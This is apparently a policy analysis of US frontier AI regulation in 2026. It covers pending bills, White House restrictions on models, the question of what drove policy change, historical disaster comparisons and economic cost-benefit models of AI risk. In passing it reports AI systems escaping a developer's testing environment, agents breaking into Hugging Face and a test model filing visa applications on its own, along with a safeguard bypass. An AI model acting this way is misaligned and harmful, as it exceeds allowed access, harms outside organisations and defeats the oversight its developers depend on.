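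Under the bill, verifiers would decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. This is the right question in principle, but nobody can yet answer it with numbers, and two honest verifiers could easily disagree. A verifier that gets it wrong could lose its license but would otherwise be almost immune from lawsuits, since victims could sue only over death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct.

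Obernolte introduced the bill on July 23, a week after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion into its systems. Co-sponsor Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said that an AI system had just broken out of its developer's testing environment and that such incidents "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). The bill fits that incident better than SB 53 because it makes any loss of control over a frontier model reportable, whether or not someone gets hurt. However, the sponsors had been writing the bill for months and its main provisions were already in the June draft, so the breach gave them an argument for a bill they already had.

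#### How the bill would have changed the June shutdown

The FRONTIER Act would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". Such a risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final order 90 days. The secretary could renew a final order only after a new finding based on current facts. The penalty for breaking an order would be up to $10 million a day.

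Under these rules Lutnick could not have shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with a letter that gave no reasons. He would have had to describe the danger, state what would end the order and send a copy to Congress within three days. He would also have struggled to show that one bypass threatened an imminent catastrophe when other models could also write the code it produced.

Anthropic would still have had little help from the courts. With a limited exception, the bill prevents judges from reviewing a provisional order until a final one follows. The secretary has up to 30 days to decide a company's request for a hearing, which is longer than the 18 days the June shutdown lasted. The bill makes this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophe, but Lutnick relied on a different ground, the risk of access by foreign intelligence services, and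 a future secretary could do the same.

#### Testing and shutdown bills

A bill from Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would have the Energy Department run a program to test advanced AI for dangers that include loss of human control. The department already runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, so it has secure buildings and scientists used to secret work. Hawley said the administration was doing some of this informally and he wanted "a little more process around it" (Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026)). Of all the bills, this one would require the least change in what the White House already does.

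The kill-switch bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, deals with models that have already gone wrong. A kill switch would work on models that run on the developer's own computers, but not on copies that other people have downloaded. It would also have done little about the Hugging Face breach, because a developer has to notice a problem before it can shut a model down, and OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing.

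John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was working with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, on a bill that builds on their earlier one about AI innovation and accountability. Thune could bring the bill to the Senate floor himself, so his involvement matters more than most sponsors'. But he told reporters in September that he did not know whether it would get "any traction".

#### The stronger proposals of late 2026

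On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Jacobs described it as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states, and Maloy said it left room for Utah to set its own safeguards (the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, the other House proposal that would leave stronger state laws in place, sets no binding federal safety standards and again relies on outside verifiers.

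The SAFE AI Act goes much further. Hashim and colleagues report that it would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. The commerce secretary could block a model that did not meet federal standards. Developers would be liable when their models unintentionally harmed outsiders, which would have given Hugging Face a clear claim against OpenAI. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require people to supervise AI research. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

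The bill's provision for testing models before internal use would cover research models like those involved in the 2026 break-ins, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. New safeguards came much sooner than that after the discovery of the incidents in OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests.

Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, has proposed full licensing in the Senate. Under his MONITOR Act, no one could release an advanced model without approval. The act would, in a sense, put what the administration did to GPT-5.6 into law and apply it to everyone. Companies would have the known procedure they lacked in June, but every release would have to wait for it.

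### The Speaker's case for self-regulation

None of these bills had much chance of passing before the election. House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The House did pass a bill that week about who pays for the electricity that data centers use.

On September 15, after AI executives had called for restraint, House Speaker Mike Johnson said fears that AI could wipe out humanity were overstated. He said companies could police themselves and, if they wanted to slow down, should do so without waiting for the government to tell them. He ruled out a moratorium on AI development because the United States would "lose our edge to China".

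Johnson had a point about the executives, who were free to slow down and mostly had not. But none of the leading bills contained a moratorium. The FRONTIER Act would let a company keep developing AI as long as it published its plans, reported accidents and let outsiders check its work. If Johnson objects to stopping AI development, his objection doesn't apply to that bill. He would need to show that its requirements would slow companies enough to help China, which he didn't try to do.

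Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, argued against self-regulation on the Senate floor the same day. She wanted colleagues to stop saying that the industry "can do what it wants" and called for strong federal standards with independent testing. She also opposes preempting state laws if the federal standard is weak. Her argument is strongest on testing, because no law required Anthropic to search the records that revealed break-ins by its models.

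Some Republicans disagreed with Johnson. Tillis, who cast the only vote for the moratorium on state laws in 2025, rejected Trump's description of AI danger as a hoax. He wanted the industry to draft its own rules in a kind of Manhattan Project, and Congress could then turn some of them into law. On September 16, Trahan and Beyer led members of both parties in urging House leaders to act immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). Yet Republican senators barely discussed AI regulation at their policy lunch that week. Members of both parties supported regulation, but their support was spread over too many bills and was weakest among the people who decide what gets a vote.

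### What the polls measure

The public is more worried about AI than the Republican leadership is. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll published on October 8, 2026, found that 64% of US adults held that view and 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. Majorities of both Republicans and Democrats said it was developing too fast. In a September poll by Quinnipiac University, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, a fear that Johnson called overstated.

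A single poll can mislead because of its wording. A question about human survival introduces a frightening idea to people who may never have considered it, and "somewhat concerned" is an easy answer to give. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) compared five surveys that asked in different ways, and negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five. The general mood therefore does not depend on one pollster's phrasing.

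Unease about AI doesn't necessarily mean support for a specific rule. People may think AI is moving too fast because they fear for their jobs, dislike data centers or worry about their children's homework, and the FRONTIER Act would address none of these. Respondents also didn't have to weigh the drawbacks of regulation. A better test of support would describe a specific duty, such as independent testing before release, and mention its likely drawbacks, such as delays or losing ground to China.

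Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, came somewhat closer with a poll on the 2028 presidential race that found voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown. But "slowdown" could mean anything from a safety test to a moratorium. Some supporters might oppose government licensing, and others might find the FRONTIER Act far too weak.

Willingness to vote on the issue is weaker still. According to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026), AI was rarely the main issue in the midterm campaigns. A voter can be seriously worried about AI and still choose a candidate for their position on prices or immigration. This helps explain how Johnson and Trump could, for at least one election, dismiss a concern that most Republicans seem to share. Some members of their party think dismissing it would be too risky in the next election. Moran has argued that Republicans who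 want to win in 2028 should answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let the country move fast.

### The midterms and the money behind them

Democrats won both chambers and will take control in January 2027. AI played a small part in the campaign, so the result is poor evidence that voters wanted AI regulation. It will still affect regulation because it changes who runs the committees.

Investors seem to have expected some effect. Smith reports that technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the election. The fall reflects shareholders' expectations about profits, and they may have been thinking about data centers, taxes or monopoly law as much as model safety. A rule that made AI companies pay for harm they now impose on others would also lower their share prices, even if it left the country better off.

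The AI industry funded both sides of the debate over regulation in the midterm campaign, though not equally. Leading the Future, a group of political committees whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced that it had raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favor light, national rules. In February 2026 Anthropic said it would give $20 million to Public First Action, which Carson helped found and which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

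It is hard to say what effect this money had. Political committees like to back candidates who are already likely to win, so a high success rate is weak evidence of influence, and AI committees have often run advertisements about other subjects. The party less friendly to the light-touch approach did well in November, which suggests that the larger fund did not get the Congress it preferred. Hashim and colleagues expect AI spending to be far higher in 2028 than in the midterms.

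In June, Carson's advocacy group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. She narrowed the preemption in her bill in July, and by December she had abandoned preemption in favor of stronger state laws. The advertisements may have helped, but other Democrats were making the same complaint to her, and after the election she had less need to offer Republicans a concession.

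### What could survive a veto

All the bills now before Congress will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. A week after the election, Democrats were already preparing new bills on independent testing, consumer protection and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), which drew on a Reuters report.

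A majority is not enough to enact them. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Democrats will need many Republican votes for that. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) concluded that only light-touch regulation could get past both a Congress that wants rules and a president who doesn't. Cato would welcome that outcome, but the vote counts support the prediction. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor and the MONITOR Act has none, and Trump is unlikely to sign a law that specifies when he may restrict a model.

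Narrower measures have better prospects. Congress could give CAISI a firm legal basis and more money. Republicans such as Ted Budd might support this because they already want CAISI to publish more. Congress could also adopt Hawley's testing program, or require companies to report break-ins by their models, which Trump's task force has demanded although no law requires it. Trump might also accept stronger duties in return for preemption, but Democrats have moved away from that bargain over the past six months.

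Congress could also attach AI rules to a bill that the president can hardly refuse. In December 2020, during his first term, Trump vetoed the annual defense bill, partly because it did not repeal the law that shields internet companies from lawsuits over what their users post. Both chambers overrode him within ten days. Republicans were voting for soldiers' pay and weapons rather than technology policy, which is why attaching a measure to such a bill can work even if the measure would fail alone.

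From January, Democratic committee chairs can subpoena AI companies and officials without the president's signature, which could reveal why Lutnick acted as he did in June. Democrats can also keep a preemption bill off the floor in either chamber, so Congress probably can't preempt SB 53 or the RAISE Act before 2029.

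## Did capability drive the change? The order of events and earlier industries

Congress passed no frontier AI law in 2026 and few voters chose a candidate because of AI, so that year's federal changes came from the White House and its agencies. Many commentators attribute these changes to the models. In early May, Tech Brew's *The AI laissez-faire era may be over* said that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had likely forced the administration to reverse course. That is plausible, but new people also took over AI policy that spring, companies lobbied hard, and an election was coming.

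If rising capability moves policy, the government can be expected to tighten control soon after a model shows a dangerous new ability. Officials would cite that ability as their reason, and the new controls would address it rather than some other complaint about AI. Bigger shocks would also bring stronger controls.

### How well the dates fit

The order of events in spring 2026 fits well with the idea that capability drove the change. In March the White House was still advising Congress against creating a new AI regulator. Anthropic announced Mythos in April, and by early May officials had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on plans for a formal government review of new models. Trump signed the testing order on June 2 and a directive on AI for the national security agencies on June 6. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, interpreted the order and the directive together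 as a turn away from the freedom that companies had enjoyed.

Officials also gave concern about AI's capabilities as a reason, as we would expect if capability drove the change. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about what Mythos could do to the financial sector, and that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was receptive to his concerns.

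The best evidence that capability drove the change is the subject of the June order. The order covers hacking, which Mythos had just shown it could do, but leaves out biological weapons, although the administration had raised concerns about both in its 2025 action plan. It also does nothing about data centers, jobs or children's education, the subjects voters complained about most. If the administration had mainly been responding to general unease about AI, it would probably have written a different order.

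But the action plan had called for government testing nine months before anyone outside Anthropic could use Mythos, so the policy did not begin with the model. People inside the government also disagreed about the decision. After CAISI announced its testing agreements in May, it was told to take the announcement down while the White House worked on the order, a person familiar with the matter told Axios.

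The events of September fit badly with the idea that capability drove the change. In April, Mythos had only demonstrated its abilities, but by September models from two companies had broken into real organizations. The industry's warnings had also grown stronger. On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Boak (2026), in *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails*, reported for the Associated Press that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that slowing down would be worth it. Scribner (2026), in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, counted Trump's "strong and smart president" post two days after Amodei's warning as his third rejection of AI safety rules in three days. The Accord that followed on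 September 29 is only a voluntary pledge.

| What the models showed or did | Next federal step | Degree of control |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview finds and exploits software flaws (April) | Executive order of June 2 | Voluntary pre-release testing |
| Amazon researchers get past Fable 5's filters (June) | Commerce letter of June 12 | Ad hoc restriction |
| GPT-5.6 comes close to Mythos at hacking (June) | White House request to limit the launch | Ad hoc restriction, by request |
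| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face (disclosed July 16) | The Accord, 75 days later | Voluntary pledge |
| An Anthropic test model submits visa applications (reported in October) | Task force warning to all AI companies | None in law |

So the response was strongest in June, when most of the evidence was about what models could do, and weaker after models had caused real damage.

This could still fit the capability explanation in two ways. Officials may have found the July breach less alarming than Mythos, which threatened the software that banks run on. In the breach, OpenAI's agents took a limited amount of data from one technology company, and no public service failed. Or officials may have felt they already had the tools they needed. Trump boasted in September that his administration had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, which suggests that he saw the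 June shutdown as a reason not to write rules.

The Accord covers the hacking of outside systems, so the July incidents seem to have shaped it, but they did not lead the government to ask more firmly.

### Sacks, Wiles and Bessent

David Sacks, who had championed deregulation as Trump's AI adviser, left that post on March 26. Wiles and Bessent then took over much of his role, and Tech Brew described them as more hands-on and more concerned with security. Because Sacks left only a week or two before Anthropic announced Mythos, the dates alone can't show which event mattered more.

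Mitchell (2026), in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*, reported that Sacks had reached the 130-day limit for special government employees. The Week relayed a claim that the White House had pushed him out, which, if true, might have been an early sign of a policy shift already under way. The limit is a more believable explanation than an unannounced change of policy, although it had evidently been flexible, since he had held the job for more than a year.

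Sacks also kept much of his influence. He became co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, and on May 21 he telephoned Trump and helped to stop the draft order. Since he could still do that from outside, losing his title cannot fully explain the policy change. Trump signed a version of the order anyway 12 days later, on June 2, and Lutnick and the White House held back two companies' models that month.

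Bessent's role suggests that the personnel and capability explanations overlap. Amazon contacted him about the hole in Fable's safeguards, even though the Treasury does not oversee AI testing. As treasury secretary, he was responsible for the stability of the banks, so he had a professional reason to care about a model that could break into them. He was in a position to act because Sacks had left, but without Mythos it is hard to see why the Treasury would have become involved in AI safety at all.

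The White House also remained divided over Mythos, and its policy on any given day depended partly on who had last spoken to the president. The Daily Beast's *Secret White House Rift Leaks After Trump's Sudden U-Turn* described three warring factions after the May withdrawal. By June, Bessent's side and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, were accusing each other of doing too little and interfering too much.

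### Lobbying by the companies

Lobbying is the best explanation for why the White House dropped the order on May 21. Trump said only that he "didn't like certain aspects" of it (Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*). According to Semafor, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks persuaded the White House to drop it by appealing to sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. Musk denied this and wrote that he had spoken to Trump only after the decision.

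The industry was not united, though. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated they favored the voluntary testing in the draft. The lobbyists also won less than it seemed at the time, because they shortened the period of government access but the testing scheme survived. Lobbying in the spring therefore affected the terms of the policy more than its direction.

It counted for more in September, when the administration was considering some kind of AI regulator and Zuckerberg reportedly called Trump about the idea. The industry would have run either of the bodies under discussion, according to Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*. Later that month Zuckerberg pitched a safety accord at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, and then drafted it himself, according to press reports cited by Stan (2026), in *‘This is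 a start’*. The accord had no penalties, which is unsurprising given that the head of an AI company drafted it.

However, events do not fit a simple theory that the government does what AI companies want. Amodei, Altman and Musk all publicly asked for more government oversight in September. Vice President Vance compared the requests to "a Trojan horse", presumably because large companies can use rules to keep out smaller competitors. The outcome seems to have depended on which executives the president listened to. The executives who called for oversight in public may also not have pressed for any particular law in private, but the public record is not enough to tell.

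### The election

Republicans had good reason to worry about AI before the November midterms. ABC News' *Trump breaks with many Republican midterm candidates, voters on key tech issues* (2026) described Trump as at odds with much of his party on AI, and his approval rating had fallen to record lows. The Associated Press reported that the September 29 meeting was meant to address Americans' fears about AI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Tech leaders sign accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

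This could explain why Trump went from calling the fears a hoax to a signing ceremony in 15 days, even though no comparable breach came to light in that time. It does not explain why he called them a hoax seven weeks before an election. A pledge of self-policing was also an odd way to reassure voters. Basu (2026), in *Trump, Big AI go all-in together*, cited a Quinnipiac poll in which 74% of Americans said they lacked trust in AI executives.

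The pressure may have been weaker than it looked. A New York Times/Siena poll in mid-September gave Republicans a small edge on which party voters trusted more with AI. Rothschild (2026) called this the party's only bright spot in the poll (*Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). Democrats did not test AI as a line of attack on a large scale until late October, a month after the Accord, when they bought $4 million of advertising in key House races (Curi, 2026, *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz*).

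A different version of the electoral explanation is more convincing. *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reported that by early October industry leaders were bracing for a Democratic Congress. Companies that expect a hostile legislature have a reason to sign a mild agreement beforehand so they can point to it later. This would also explain why the task force continued after the election and set deadlines in December, when reassuring voters could no longer affect the result.

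### Control over the companies

Another possibility is that the administration mainly wanted power over AI companies and used safety as a reason to take it. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began in February, before Mythos, and the Pentagon was objecting to limits that Anthropic had placed on its own model. Trump's claim that a strong president is the only guardrail AI needs also fits this explanation, as does *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story that PBS News carried after the election. According to the story, CAISI's staff had begun reporting informally to a White House office. The center is supposed to be independent, so the arrangement raised concerns that politics might affect its tests.

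Officials' wish for control best explains the form of the policy. They kept choosing requests, private letters and pledges, which they could adjust or withdraw, over published rules that would also have bound them. This explanation fits both June and September, while the capability explanation fits well only for June.

A desire for control does not by itself explain the timing or the targets well, since the administration could have started with any model in 2025. It waited until models could do what Mythos did. It then held back OpenAI's comparable model too, but apparently not weaker ones from other companies. Most likely, Mythos and its successors led officials to intervene, and the administration's preference for discretion determined how they did it.

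### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Two episodes are too few to settle whether capability drives restrictions, but some future releases would help. The most useful test would be a model as good at hacking as Mythos from a company whose leader is close to Trump. If capability drives restrictions, the White House should hold that model back too. If it allowed the release, control or lobbying would be the better explanation. A model that was dangerous in biology but ordinary at hacking would show whether officials respond to danger in general or only to the kind that frightened the banks.

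Internal documents could help show what drove the change. If drafts of a review scheme existed before April, Mythos can't have caused them. Bessent's and Wiles's messages from April and May would show whether they were reacting to briefings about the model or had already wanted oversight. The new committee chairs could subpoena these records, though the White House may resist.

A bill that set out when the government may restrict a model would be another test of whether capability drove the change. A president would have some reason to sign it if he were worried mainly about capability, because it would give him firmer legal powers, but he would veto it if he mainly wanted discretion.

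The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on December 5 are a large new shock. The National Security Agency had already told operators of the most sensitive networks to speed up their move to new encryption, but that instruction doesn't apply to AI developers. It should be clearer by spring whether the government will now ask more of the developers.

### What political scientists expect from disasters

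The dangers of some earlier industries also became public before the law addressed them. *Bridging the Gap* (2021), a paper on cooperation among AI policy researchers, observed that high-profile incidents had already driven several smaller shifts in AI policy. Its examples include a California law requiring bots to identify themselves and opposition to a discriminatory algorithm in Britain's visa system. But because these are all cases where policy shifted, they don't show how often incidents leave policy unchanged.

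John Kingdon interviewed people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington in the late 1970s, and drew on 247 of these interviews in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). The book describes three "streams" that run more or less separately. People recognize problems, specialists work out proposals, and the political mood and the party in power change. A law becomes likely when all three streams come together, a moment Kingdon called a "policy window". These windows close quickly, so people with a proposal often keep it ready and wait for a suitable problem. Kingdon thought a disaster rarely produces a law by itself.

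Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defined a "potential focusing event" as one that is sudden and fairly rare, causes harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, affects a definable place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at about the same time. He found that such events change policy more readily where an organized group already wants the change. Seismologists and engineers formed such a group for earthquakes, but there was much less of one for hurricanes.

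The Hugging Face breach meets most of Birkland's definition, since it was sudden and revealed the possibility of something worse. But the people it harmed were hard to see. Mythos fits less well because it was a company's announcement about a product. It harmed no one, and specialists had to explain why it was frightening. That may be why it moved a few officials who understood banking and security but did not move Congress.

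### Drugs in 1937 and 1962

In the autumn of 1937 a Tennessee company, S. E. Massengill, sold a liquid form of the antibiotic sulfanilamide dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison. More than 100 people died, many of them children. No federal law required the company to test the mixture for safety. The Food and Drug Administration could seize it only because the label called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. The agency had to stretch a labeling rule to act, much as Lutnick later stretched rules on foreign access to stop a model with an unreliable filter.

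A bill to strengthen the drug law had been stuck in Congress since 1933. After the deaths, its supporters added a requirement that companies show that a new drug was safe before selling it, and Franklin Roosevelt signed the bill in June 1938, about eight months after the poisonings.

The sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 children worldwide. Relatively few were American, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had repeatedly refused to approve it for sale. Most of the American cases came from samples the manufacturer had given to doctors. Senator Estes Kefauver's drug bill, which grew out of his investigation of high prices, had been losing ground when The Washington Post told Kelsey's story in July 1962. The bill became law within three months.

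The 1962 amendments did not closely match the harm thalidomide had caused. They made relevant changes by tightening the approval process and requiring consent from people in drug trials. But their most important requirement was proof that a drug works, and thalidomide's problem was that it was unsafe. Economists later blamed that requirement for slowing the arrival of new drugs. The amendments left out price controls, which had been Kefauver's original aim.

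### Three Mile Island and the financial crisis

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 killed nobody, and most later studies found little or no effect on health. Congress passed no sweeping nuclear safety law in response, and had little need to, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission already licensed every reactor. The commission paused new licenses and ordered changes to control rooms, training and emergency plans.

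The industry also set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, within nine months. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's study of the institute, found that this self-regulation worked unusually well. The companies knew that one more accident could ruin all of them, and a regulator with the power to close plants backed the institute. AI companies may share that fear, but no such regulator backs the Accord.

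The financial crisis of 2008 did much more visible harm. Millions of Americans lost jobs or homes, yet 22 months passed between the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers and the Dodd–Frank Act of July 2010. Parts of the law had been proposed beforehand, such as the consumer protection agency that Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, suggested in 2007, but much had to be written from scratch. Although Democrats held the White House and both chambers of Congress, the bill got only 60 votes in the Senate. Small banks helped it pass by bargaining for exemptions instead of joining the large banks in all-out opposition.

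### Equifax, Sandy Hook and a pipeline

Many serious harms have produced no comparable law. In 2017 intruders stole Social Security numbers and other personal data of about 147 million people from the credit bureau Equifax, using a software flaw for which a fix had been available for about two months. Executives apologized at hearings, and members of both parties expressed outrage. Congress still passed no comparable law, although it had been considering data security bills for more than a decade.

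Congress passed none of the bills. Banks and retailers disagreed about who should pay when customers' data leaked, and legislators disagreed about whether a federal standard should displace state laws, as they now do over AI. Seven weeks after Equifax announced its breach, the Senate voted 51–50 to cancel a rule that would have made it easier to join class actions against financial companies. In 2018, Congress made credit freezes free as part of a law that mainly loosened Dodd–Frank. Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million in a settlement with federal agencies and the states, but Congress did not impose a general duty on other companies to secure their data.

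The victims of the Equifax breach were numerous but hard to picture, but even visible suffering does not always lead to new laws. After the murder of 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut in December 2012, polls put support for wider background checks on gun buyers at around 90%. A bill to require them got only 54 of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate, because a well-organized minority opposed it and cared about it more than most of its supporters did. Congress passed no significant gun law until 2022, after another school massacre.

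But cyberattacks can lead to binding rules. In May 2021 criminals locked the computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half of the East Coast's fuel. The company shut the pipeline for several days, and drivers queued for petrol. Until then, the Transportation Security Administration had relied on voluntary guidelines for pipeline security. Within three weeks it ordered pipeline companies to report cyberattacks within 12 hours, using the power over transport security that Congress gave it after the September 11 attacks. In 2022 Congress told CISA to write a wider reporting rule for critical infrastructure.

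### What separated the cases

| Case | Visible victims | Bill already drafted | Agency in place | Industry | Federal result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulfanilamide, 1937 | Over 100 dead | Yes | Yes, with weak powers | Partly divided | Drug safety law in about eight months |
| Thalidomide, 1962 | Thousands of children, mostly abroad | Yes | Yes | Fought price controls hardest | Stronger drug law in three months |
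| Three Mile Island, 1979 | None, but wide alarm | No | Yes, with strong powers | United in fear of another accident | Binding agency orders, no sweeping law |
| Financial crisis, 2008 | Millions | In part | Yes, several | Divided by size | Dodd–Frank in 22 months |
| Equifax, 2017 | Many, but hard to picture | Yes | Yes, with limited powers | Divided over who pays | Free credit freezes |
| Sandy Hook, 2012 | 26 dead | In part | Yes, with limited powers | United against | No significant law for over nine years |
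| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Drivers without fuel | In part | Yes, with strong powers | No organized revolt | Binding order in three weeks |
| Frontier AI, 2026 | A few companies | Yes | CAISI, with no power to compel | Divided | Pledges and ad hoc restrictions |

Eight hand-picked cases can't prove a rule, but they cast doubt on some simple theories. None of the four conditions was enough on its own. For example, Sandy Hook had very sympathetic victims, and Equifax had several bills waiting.

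Having an agency that could issue binding orders sped up regulation the most. The pipeline and nuclear regulators issued such orders without waiting for Congress, even after events in which nobody died. Having a bill already drafted saved time when there were enough votes to pass it. The comparison between the 1962 drug law, which took three months, and the financial law, which took 22 months after Lehman's collapse, suggests this, though the financial law was also far larger.

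Divisions within an industry helped regulation pass in 2010, when small banks had something to gain from a deal, but hurt its chances after the Equifax breach, when banks and retailers each wanted the other to bear the cost. The AI industry's split looks more like the one in 2010, because Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for rules that would apply to themselves. But they compete with companies that would prefer not to have such rules, and Vance's suspicion shows how easily opponents can dismiss their requests as self-serving.

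By this comparison, a binding law in 2026 would have been surprising. Frontier AI had bills and a divided industry, but few Americans could name anyone hurt by a rogue model, and CAISI can't order a company to do anything. Congress's failure to act after July is therefore only weak evidence against the view that capability drove the change. The White House's mildness in September is stronger evidence against it, because the executive branch had shown in June that it could act within days and without Congress.

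The history also gives a reason to pay attention to bills that currently have no chance of passing. Basu warned that if self-regulation fails, Washington may step in only after the damage. Congress would then probably turn to a bill that had already been drafted, as it did with Kefauver's. If AI agents shut down a group of hospitals in 2027, the available drafts would be the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act. Congress would vote quickly on their provisions on state law, liability and automated research, whether or not those provisions were relevant to hospitals.

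## Economic theory: when a rule costs less than its absence

To judge whether one of these bills would leave the country better off, economists compare the cost of a rule with the harm it prevents. Since 2023 a few of them have built formal models of that trade-off for AI. Their conclusions range from decades of caution to faster adoption, largely because they make different assumptions about how society discovers that a technology is dangerous and whether it can then turn back.

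### The break-even test

A rule, like the truck's brake service, is worth having if it prevents more expected harm than it costs. The condition is Δp × L > C, where Δp is the fall in the probability of the harm, L is the size of the loss and C is the cost of the rule. That cost includes compliance staff, auditors' fees and the value of products that arrive late or never.

In an example with invented numbers, a rule on frontier models costs $2 billion a year and lowers the yearly chance of an AI-enabled attack from 1.0% to 0.5%. The attack would do $500 billion of damage, so the rule prevents $2.5 billion of expected harm a year, $500 million more than it costs. To break even, the rule has to cut the yearly chance by at least 0.4 percentage points ($2 billion divided by $500 billion).

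| Case | Cut needed to break even | Cut achieved | Expected harm prevented per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 0.4 points | 0.5 points | $2.5 billion | Pays |
| Greater capability doubles the loss to $1 trillion | 0.2 points | 0.5 points | $5 billion | Pays |
| Foreign models outside the rule undo half its benefit | 0.4 points | 0.25 points | $1.25 billion | Fails |
| Both changes together | 0.2 points | 0.25 points | $2.5 billion | Pays |

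Greater capability strengthens the case for a rule only if the danger grows faster than the value of what the rule delays. Better models also do more good, so delaying them costs more. If the loss and the rule's cost both double, the break-even point stays at 0.4 points.

The starting risk also matters. If the yearly chance of the attack were only 0.3%, even a perfect rule could not cut it by 0.4 percentage points, so a $2 billion rule would not be worth its cost.

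A package of rules can also pass the test while one part of it fails. Suppose Congress adds a licensing requirement that costs another $1.3 billion and cuts the yearly chance of harm by another 0.2 percentage points, which is worth $1 billion. The whole package costs $3.3 billion and prevents $3.5 billion of harm, yet the country would do better to drop the licensing requirement. It therefore makes more sense to weigh the costs and benefits of each requirement than those of regulation as a whole.

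### How much extinction risk is growth worth?

The test above requires a dollar figure for the loss, which is hard to supply for human extinction. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how large a risk of extinction a society should accept in return for much faster growth.

In Jones's simple model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones says he made up the 1%. As people get richer, a further 10% of consumption adds less to their lives, and they have more to lose by dying. He measures what they have to lose as the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. For the average American, a year of life is usually valued at about $250,000 and consumption is about $40,000, so the ratio is about 6. Society should stop using the AI when the ratio reaches the growth rate divided by the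 yearly risk, which here is 10% ÷ 1% = 10.

How soon the ratio climbs from 6 to 10 depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number, γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. The ratio then rises only with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption has to grow about 55-fold before society should stop. That takes 40 years, so a society with these preferences should accept about a 33% chance of extinction over that time.

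If γ is 2, well-being cannot rise above a certain ceiling, however much people consume. The ratio reaches 10 once consumption has grown by 57%, so society should stop using the AI after four and a half years, having run a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should stop at a ratio of 5. Americans have already passed that ratio, so they should not use the AI at all under either assumption about γ.

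Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble at the start. Its results are the highest one-time risk of extinction that society should accept:

| How fast extra consumption loses value | 10% growth | 10% growth, and death rates halve | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ close to 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
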